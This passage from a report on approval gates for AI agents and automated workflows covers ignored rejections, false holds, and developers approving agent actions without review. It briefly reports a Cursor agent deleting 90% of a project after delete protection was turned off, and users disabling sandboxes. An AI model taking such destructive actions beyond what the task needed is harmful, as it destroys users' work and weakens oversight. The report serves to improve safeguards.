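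A lost approval produces a false hold. An ignored rejection is more serious because it has the same result as a false pass, even though the validator or reviewer was right. Deng and colleagues found ignored rejections in public workflows for n8n, a tool that connects online services. Of the 59 workflows in which they could compare approval with rejection, four acted after a rejection. Three never checked whether the person had approved, and went on to send a customer a reply, queue a video for production or publish a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection branch but recorded the status as "Approved".

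The four make up 6.8% of the sample, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7% to 16.2%. The researchers had selected workflows with approval steps that they could interpret, so the figure does not estimate how common the fault is elsewhere. All four contained an approval step, so someone who looked only for that step would have concluded they were safe.

An operator can find such faults by testing the gate with both a failed and a passing result. For the migration, the operator first gives the gate a failed result and checks in the database that the deletion does not happen, then gives it a passing result and checks that it does. The operator should repeat the test after every software update.

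A running list of approved but unfinished actions can help with lost approvals. In a sample of 30 tasks, each run five times, GPT-6.1 Sol completed 142 of 150 approved runs without such a list and all 150 with it, though the difference could be due to chance. A list in the model's prompt would not have fixed CrewAI's queue, because that fault was outside the model.

### Pressure to loosen the gate

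False holds can undo much of a gate's benefit if people start to override them. In the earlier example of 10,000 migrations, the gate held back 450 failed migrations and 475 successful ones, so just over half of the holds were wrong. Suppose the staff cannot tell which holds are wrong and, under pressure to finish, override half of all the holds at random. Another 225 failed migrations then pass the gate, and the share of opened phases that follow a failed migration rises from 0.55% to about 2.9%.

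In some of Zhong and colleagues' reports, people removed protections that got in their way. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. In other cases, sandboxes (restricted environments for running commands) blocked legitimate work so often that users disabled them. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the 290 reports.

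*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. It asked about seven types of action, such as reading secret files and running destructive commands. Of the respondents, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. Even among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% did so.

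Developers facing greater risk did not review agents' actions more closely. For six of the seven types of action, developers of safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than other developers. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for how long and how often people had used agents.

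The survey's answers are self-reported and its sample is not representative, so it does not show that delay or false holds caused the behaviour. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. None of these studies measured how often operators loosen a staged gate.

One remedy is to ask users for fewer decisions. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that automatically approving commands inside a sandbox reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84%. This is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly. An "always allow" button also reduces prompts but permits later actions that the user may not have considered. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an analysis of 21 proposals and five commercial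 agents, which found that a permission set in advance may not suit a later situation.

Exceptions to a gate should therefore be narrow and temporary. An exception for only the duplicate files would have left the rest of the Cursor user's project protected. Operators should also record which check causes each false hold. Fixing a faulty check can reduce delays without lowering the standard, as it did when Sion and April repaired their test software.
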